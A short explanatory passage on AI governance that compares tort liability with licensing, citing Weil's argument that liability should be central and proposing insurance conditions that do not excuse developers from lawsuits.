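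Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should be the main tool. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. His case is strongest for dangers that developers understand better than officials do, and much weaker for a disaster that might happen without a near miss first.

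A government can use both licensing and liability, and the Common Dreams essay proposes making insurance and compensation funds a condition of the licence. The licence could require strong security and tests before release, while liability would still make the developer pay the booking company's 5 million dollars. For this to work, a licence must not excuse a developer from lawsuits. Otherwise the developer would have little financial reason to fix a danger that the examiners had missed.
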